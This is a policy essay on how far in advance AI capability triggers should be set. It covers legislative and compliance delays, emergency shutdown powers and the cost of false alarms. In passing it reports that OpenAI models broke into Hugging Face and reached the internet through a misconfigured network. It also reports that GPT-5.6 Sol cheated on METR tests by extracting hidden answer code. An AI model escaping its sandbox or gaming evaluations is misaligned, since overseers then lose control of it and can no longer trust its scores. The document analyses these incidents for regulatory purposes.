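Developers' legal duties under the EU AI Act took effect a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. Shortly before that year ended, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had guided the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

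Other parts of the Act are behind schedule. Member states were supposed to set up contact points for market supervision by August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and its rules for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. A legislature that bases its buffer on the dates in a statute should expect some of them to be missed or postponed.

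In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three current bills but call timing its biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Officials would presumably spend some of that time writing standards and hiring evaluators, and companies could use it to prepare, so the 18 months cover both rule-making and compliance. Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, a 40-hour time horizon would grow over those 18 months to about 1,280 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, or to about 240 hours if it doubled every 7 months. Both are well past 167 hours.

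Congress rarely moves that fast. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, one of the SAFE AI Act's rivals, went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. More than four months after its introduction on 23 July, it had still not become law. These examples also make rule-making look quicker than it is, since only bills that pass have an end date.

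Studying the problem can by itself use up a small buffer. The White House gave its AI task force 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). At the fast pace, 120 days is slightly longer than one doubling of the time horizon.

### Complying with a rule

The most recent dated example of compliance is the accord that six AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

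The companies gave themselves three months from the signing to hire an auditor and four months to adopt standards, which left four weeks and eight weeks from the meeting that set the dates. These promises are voluntary, and a company could meet both deadlines without making any model safer. The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A written standard for such a control may exist months before a working monitor does.

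An audit takes time after the auditor is hired, and Stan notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. An auditor that started on 31 December and took as long would finish in mid-March, five and a half months after the signing.

Security takes longer. Anthropic first committed to stronger protection against theft in September 2023 and first applied it 20 months later, in May 2025. Building it may have taken less time than that. Anthropic had no model that needed the protection in 2024 and might have worked faster if it had. But the standard it met was narrower than the original, and meeting the original would have taken longer.

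Companies mostly describe their security targets using a scale from RAND. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, outlines it in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). The lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice. Level 3 is meant to deter hacking groups that do not work for a state, and higher levels are meant to deter states. Painter says that experts disagree about whether, and for how long, a company can keep out a determined state.

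RAND considered security against the most capable states out of reach for now, so there is no record of how long it takes to achieve. If, for illustration, it took three years, the horizon would double ten times in that period at 3.6 months per doubling, and the trigger would have to be set at ten minutes, roughly the horizon of GPT-4o. At 7 months per doubling, the trigger would be 4.7 hours. Leading models passed both levels long ago, so a trigger can no longer leave enough time for this work. A legislature that wants this protection should therefore require the work to begin on a fixed date.

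### The delays in doublings

The table shows each delay divided by the doubling time. The last column shows whether a one-doubling buffer would cover the delay, assuming no detection lag or jumps between releases.

| Step | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months | Covered by one doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Making the rule** | | | | |
| White House task force's report | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Only at 7 months |
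| SB 53, introduction to effect | 11.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | No |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, passage to most measures | 18 | 5.0 | 2.6 | No |
| EU AI Act, entry into force to enforcement | 24 | 6.7 | 3.4 | No |
| **Complying with it** | | | | |
| Hiring an outside auditor | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Adopting minimum control standards | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Only at 7 months |
| Hiring an auditor and completing an eleven-week audit | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Only at 7 months |
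| Anthropic's stronger security, promise to use | 20 | 5.6 | 2.9 | No |
| Security against the most capable states | unknown | unknown | unknown | Almost certainly not |

At the fast pace, a one-doubling buffer gives a company enough time to hire an auditor but not to receive the auditor's findings. It is also about two weeks too short for the control standards. At the slow pace, the buffer is long enough for everything the companies promised under the accord, with at least a month to spare. At either pace, it is too short to put a new law or strong security in place.

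On the same figures, a legislature that starts now has about seven months at the fast pace before the leading models reach a 167-hour time horizon. That is enough time for the accord's measures and a first audit, but not for a law to pass and take effect as quickly as SB 53 did. At the slow pace, the legislature has a little over 14 months. A law like SB 53 would then take effect two and a half months before the models reach 167 hours, and companies would have to do most of their preparation while the bill was still in the legislature.

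### Ways to shorten the response

Passing the law early saves the most time. A legislature can enact duties that take effect only when a model reaches the trigger, so the buffer doesn't need to include time for rule-making. The EU is now in roughly this position for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It would still have to investigate a dangerous model, but it would not need a new law.

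The argument against legislating early is that legislators know too little. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53's first year, describes a dilemma in which a premature response may entrench ineffective policies and a late one could leave society exposed. SB 53 was designed to produce evidence for later laws. Dormant duties make the dilemma less severe because they require little of a developer until its model reaches the trigger. The dilemma remains, however, since legislators may choose the wrong safeguard as well as the wrong trigger. A statute could reduce that risk by setting the aim, such as resistance to hacking groups, and letting a regulator update the technical requirements.

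Developers can also prepare safeguards before they need them. Anthropic had prepared for so long that its response time for Claude Opus 4 was close to zero. Painter thinks conditional commitments encourage such preparation. A company's leaders may see security as peripheral until they realise that missing safeguards could delay their next model, and then they hire people earlier. A binding law should encourage preparation more strongly, because a company can't drop it when the deadline approaches.

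Small companies have fewer people to spare for preparation. Painter describes firms that reach the forefront of AI research with fewer than 30 people, and says such a firm might have to halt its research and move the whole team to security. A law could give these firms more time by setting a lower trigger for them, but the obligation would then apply to them sooner. Painter would prefer to make strong security much cheaper to adopt, which would shorten the response time for everyone.

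Evaluators already working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could run their tests before internal use began. This would cut the detection lag in the earlier example from 3.5 months to two weeks. For a six-month response at the fast pace, that would raise the trigger from 27 hours to 48, ignoring jumps.

Finding the evaluators is harder. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people, so the unit could run about 14 studies of that size at once if its staff did nothing else. That is enough for the few leading developers, but not once the trigger covers most of the industry.

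In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Private testing firms could fill the gap, but Lorica compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. A regulator could choose the testers and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no tester depended on a favourable result for its next contract.

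### Emergency powers and their triggers

An order to stop using a model can take effect the same day because nothing has to be built first. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make such orders available almost immediately, long before its other measures. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm".

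A government with the power to order a model switched off in an emergency could manage with a smaller buffer, but developers would lose working time. With a one-doubling buffer at the fast pace and a safeguard that needs six months, the model would reach the hazardous horizon 2.4 months before the safeguard was ready, and an emergency order would have to keep it switched off throughout that gap. If the safeguard took 20 months, the halt would last more than 16, and officials would be under heavy pressure to lift it early.

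The main objection to relying on emergency powers is that a fast order is useful only if officials know when to give it. Evaluators cannot measure "catastrophic harm" or the "serious and immediate danger" that, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would justify an order under the SAFE AI Act. Officials who have never applied such a phrase to a real model may spend the emergency arguing about its meaning, both among themselves and with the developer's lawyers.

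Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill with more precise conditions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

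These conditions fit automated AI research badly. A model that sped up research while its developer remained in control would meet none of the three, however dangerous its successors might be. By the time those successors posed an imminent danger, it would be too late for advance warning. The 72-hour limit also does little to shorten the detection lag, because it runs only from the end of the assessment, which could come eleven weeks after the assessment began.

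Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar criticism from safety advocates. Narrow conditions can still be justified, because a government with a vague power could halt a company's work on weak evidence or for political reasons. The draft's fault is that its condition is met only when harm is imminent. An equally precise condition can apply earlier, for example when a model completes a named set of research tasks without help.

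A government can test a trigger before relying on it. Officials could apply the proposed wording to past incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, have two teams of evaluators judge the same model separately, and measure the time from a test result to a signed order. The wording would need work if the teams disagreed, and the buffer would have to include this delay.

Some of these triggers may have to rely on evidence other than test scores. Painter expects it to become harder to show through tests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and suggests using incident reports or measures of how much developers use AI in their own research. An incident report is quick and concrete, but it arrives after something has gone wrong. It would be a suitable trigger for a short halt of perhaps two weeks while evaluators find out whether a longer one is necessary.

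Even a well-tested emergency power needs a buffer. In the earlier comparison of duties, the trigger for an immediate halt was a time horizon of 42 hours. If officials first needed an eleven-week assessment and a 72-hour report, the trigger would fall to about 25 hours, which the leading models had already passed by November 2026.

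## Evidence on false alarms and the cost of acting early

The burden of a large buffer depends on how many developers it covers and what it requires them to do while the danger is still distant. A reporting duty that began at a time horizon of 1.7 hours would have covered more than a dozen models by June 2026, while an immediate halt at 25 hours would so far have affected only the newest models.

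### How many models each trigger catches

METR's published estimates allow a rough count. The table covers models released up to June 2026, using results from METR's newer task suite where available and from the original suite otherwise.

| Trigger | Buffer below 167 hours (doublings) | First model to reach it | Models at or past it | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 | 2 |
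| 4 hours | 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 6.4 | o3, April 2025 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 7.4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 19 | 4 |

Each doubling of the buffer halves the trigger and catches five or six more models. METR measured a little over one model a month in this range, and the longest horizon took about four months to double, so halving the trigger makes it start about four months earlier and adds the models released in those months. Once every new model from the leading companies is past eight hours, all four triggers catch those companies' new models at the same rate, but the lower triggers still catch more of the companies that are behind. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers on this list past eight hours. Google joins them at four hours and Elon Musk's xAI at one. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, missed the one-hour trigger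 by two minutes. The real numbers are higher, because METR skips some releases and has measured few models from smaller developers.

Several models are so close to a trigger that small changes in measurement would move them across it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both have horizons of 3 hours 57 minutes, so a four-hour trigger covers eight models but would cover ten if those two horizons were three minutes longer. METR first estimated o3's horizon at 94 minutes, then later at 121 minutes on the new suite. A duty triggered at two hours would therefore have begun in practice with GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after the date in the table.

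Estimates can also go back down. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3 in January. Only January's revision had put the model above the 5.2-hour trigger, so the October figure would have put it back below. A statute needs to specify whether a downward revision ends an obligation. If it does, a developer may stop work on a half-built safeguard because a third party revised its estimate.

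The eight-hour row includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a time horizon of a little over 11 hours. When METR (2026) tested this model before its release, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Without Sol, the eight-hour trigger would have applied to only one developer.

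Laws based on computing power are forecast to cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed various amounts of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 30 public models exceeded as of April 2025.

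Kumar and Manning projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. They ran the projection a thousand times with different assumptions.

| Threshold | Models above it by end of 2026 (median) | By end of 2028 (median) | By end of 2028 (90% interval) |
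|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 27 | 9 to 56 |

When applied to 2020–2023, the method produced intervals that contained every observed number. The data cover only models that are widely cited, expensive, popular or otherwise notable, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high. They could also be too low if the law applies to companies that modify someone else's model.

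The median forecasts imply 48 new models above the EU's threshold in 2028. The EU's 36 evaluators could complete about 68 assessments a year if they did nothing but studies like METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. That would cover the median forecast but not the upper forecast of 105 new models.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run avoids this growth in the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run from 2025 to 2028. A law could apply the same approach to time horizons by covering every new model whose time horizon is within two doublings of the longest measured.

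But a model doesn't become safer because a rival has overtaken it. If the leading model reached 1,000 hours, such a law would exempt a new one at 200 hours, even though it was past the hazardous horizon of 167 hours. Kumar and Manning raise the same concern about computation. A moving threshold suits duties meant to discover what the newest models can do, but protection against theft needs a fixed one, because a stolen model is as dangerous in a year as it is today.

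### Alarms that came too soon

The best-known early alarm in AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two Brown University graduates had already built a copy in August with about $50,000 worth of computing. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

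METR later put GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds, about 18 doublings below 167 hours. That comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was worried about mass-produced text, not automated research. Even so, the alarm was premature, because convincing machine-written text became a serious problem only years later, with much stronger models. The delay did little harm at the time. Outside researchers waited nine months for the full model, while OpenAI studied misuse and built a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's output. The lasting damage was to credibility, because sceptics have cited GPT-2 ever since when a company calls its own model dangerous.

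The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a more burdensome early trigger. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

Supporters can answer that a precursor has to exist before the danger does, so some present systems would naturally qualify. That answer would be enough to justify a duty to report, but not a ban. Banning systems too early has a very high cost, so under the cost-ratio rule a ban should begin only when the danger is likely. Congress could therefore check how many harmless systems have the listed traits by having evaluators apply the list to 20 or 30 existing models. If most of them qualified, the list would describe ordinary modern AI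 and be of little use for identifying precursors to superintelligence.

Lorica, who is wary of new AI regulation, sees a similar problem in proposals to ban or pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An AI system can make a single improvement or improve the process that produces further improvements. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Developers already use agents in both ways. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, and its drafters will have to answer those questions.

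A trigger in hours is easier to apply than a list of traits, but it can fire too soon. If Naam is right that horizons at work are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, a benchmark trigger fires about five doublings before models can do the same amount of real work. That is 18 months early at 3.6 months per doubling and almost three years early at 7 months. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, a fixed benchmark trigger would become more premature each year. However, the evidence covers only four months, and the 80% horizon is the less stable of the two measures.

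One way to prevent such alarms is to also require success on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomes METR's recent addition of more creative tests and is not surprised that models do poorly on them. The drawback is that adding a second condition makes the trigger fire later. If judgement matters less for automated research than Kapoor and Naam expect, the second condition would delay the safeguard needlessly.

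### What early measures cost

Misuse filters have the best published figures on false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes filters that screen questions and answers for help with dangerous weapons. In automated tests, attempts to trick the model succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. With the filters, the model took 23.7% more computation to run and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. At a billion requests a day, that would be 3.8 million more refusals daily, nearly all of them mistaken.

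A year later Anthropic published a second version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reduced refusals to 0.05% of requests and the extra computation to about 1% by running a lightweight check on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges.

The same protection cost far less in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic learned how to make its filters cheaper partly by running them on real traffic, which it was doing because it had adopted them before it was sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. A developer could take the lower cost as a reason to wait, but if every developer had waited, the cheaper version would probably have arrived later.

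The drop in the filters' computing overhead also changes how early the duty should begin. Suppose this overhead is the only drawback of acting early, and being late was originally five times as bad as being early. Under the earlier assumptions (a six-month response and an uncertainty of two doublings about the hazard), the buffer was 3.7 doublings. When the overhead falls from 24% to 1%, being late becomes about 120 times as bad as being early. The buffer then grows to 6.6 doublings, which lowers the trigger from 13 hours to under two hours. A legislature that fixed the trigger when the overhead was 24% would have set it too high for the filters available a year later.

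The effects of slowing down are harder to estimate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By that estimate, Anthropic is delaying its own schedule by 14 to 21 days for each day that dangerous capabilities are postponed.

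Much of the gap is to be expected when a single company slows down, because its competitors carry on and Anthropic itself is continuing smaller-scale research. If all the leading developers stopped development for six weeks, the world would gain about six weeks, or 0.4 doublings at the November pace. A company that acts alone bears nearly the full burden of a delay and gets little of the benefit, which is a good argument for requiring delays by law.

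The two-to-three-day figure, however, leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work makes the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Amodei also expects good practices to spread. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and such spread is more plausible for practices that are easy to adopt than for a six-week delay.

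Nobody has good figures for how much benefit from AI is delayed when legal duties begin early. Amodei cites those benefits as one reason why stopping AI development would be undesirable. The loss from a particular duty could be large or close to zero. A filter that blocks weapons research might also delay a vaccine laboratory's work for months, but a rule that keeps the newest model out of AI research for 90 days lets every hospital and university keep using the models it already has.

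It is just as hard to measure how far regulated developers fall behind unregulated ones. Lorica thinks coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition but regards short delays for safety testing as a reasonable compromise.

Regulators could get better figures on what a pause costs by collecting them whenever a company stops work. Lorica reports that in September an OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. If companies had to report how long such a pause lasted, how many machines stood idle and what they did with those machines, the next legislature would have an early cost estimate based on experience.

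### Whether false alarms wear out trust

An unnecessary alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next one. AI has had too few alarms to test this, but American forecasters have issued many thousands of tornado warnings, and about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared casualties in parts of the United States with higher and lower shares of false warnings. It used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and allowed for differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The natural explanation is that people who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again, though Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people behaved.

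Simmons and Sutter also compared how false alarms and warning time affect casualties, which bears directly on the size of a buffer. They found effects of about the same size, and concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

A later survey conflicts with the casualty figures. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto questioned more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states. People overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and their estimates were unrelated to their own county's record. The county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. Surveys rely on what people say they do, which may explain part of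 the conflict. But a large regional survey published by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues in 2015 found that people who perceived more errors, including both false alarms and missed tornadoes, trusted the Weather Service less. A regulator that waits in order to avoid every false alarm can therefore still lose the public's trust by missing a real hazard.

An experiment from the same year suggests a partial remedy. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. When the advice contained many more false alarms, the volunteers followed it less and made worse decisions. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more and make better decisions. An AI regulator could likewise announce that a model has a 5% chance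 of being able to automate research, rather than that it is dangerous, so that the announcement would not be wrong if nothing happened.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is closer to AI regulation in scale. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that experts feared was related to the 1918 pandemic virus. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but no epidemic occurred. Officials halted the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

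Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair*, criticised officials for deciding in March both to make a vaccine and to give it to everyone, as if these were a single decision, with no plan to reconsider if the virus failed to spread. They did not blame officials for taking the virus seriously. By autumn, months had passed without an outbreak. If the government had made the vaccine and stored it, the country would have been just as well prepared, at a much lower cost and without the paralysis cases.

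This lesson applies fairly well to AI, and it supports the earlier idea of requiring preparation first and the full safeguard later. The tornado evidence applies less easily. A developer can't lawfully ignore an obligation the way a family can ignore a siren, so false alarms will not directly reduce compliance with a statute. The harm would come in the legislature, where companies could cite each false alarm to argue for a higher trigger or for repeal. While the residents in Lim's survey had little idea how often their warnings were wrong, an AI company's lobbyists would know exactly how often the legal trigger had been wrong and could use that record in their arguments.

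Tornado forecasters also find out within an hour or so whether a warning was right, and they have thousands of past warnings to learn from. An AI regulator may have only a few triggers in a decade and no clear outcome for any of them.

### Tests that pay for themselves, and quiet years

A duty to test or report can be worthwhile even if no danger follows. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a reliable time horizon, but it showed how readily the model cheats, which matters to anyone who plans to let it work unsupervised.

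Tests can also save money by letting the expensive duties start later. In the earlier example, halving the uncertainty about the hazardous horizon cut the safety margin by 1.6 doublings, so the full safeguards could begin almost six months later at the fast pace. At the invented cost of $100 million a month, that saves nearly $600 million. A $50 million testing programme that achieved this would pay for itself more than ten times over, even if the danger was still years away. This calculation assumes that the tests are relevant to the hazard.

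A first year without an accident is very weak evidence that an early trigger was a false alarm. Suppose a regulator thinks the models past a trigger are equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that dangerous ones carry the 1% monthly chance of an accident assumed earlier. Even if the models are dangerous, there is an 89% chance of getting through the year without an accident. Twelve months without one should therefore lower the regulator's estimate of the probability that the models are dangerous only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to 10% would take about 18 years without an accident.

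If no accident follows the trigger, the safeguards it required may have prevented one. The models also change while the regulator waits. At 3.6 months per doubling, the longest time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a good safety record with 40-hour models is little evidence about the safety of the 400-hour models that follow.

The absence of observed harm is much stronger evidence against dangers that would be obvious if they existed, such as models with five-hour time horizons running AI research without people, than against dangers that could go unnoticed. A law could specify in advance which model failures count as evidence of a false alarm. For example, the trigger would double if models with time horizons twice as long as the trigger still failed a named set of research tasks, even though the testers had every reason to help them succeed.
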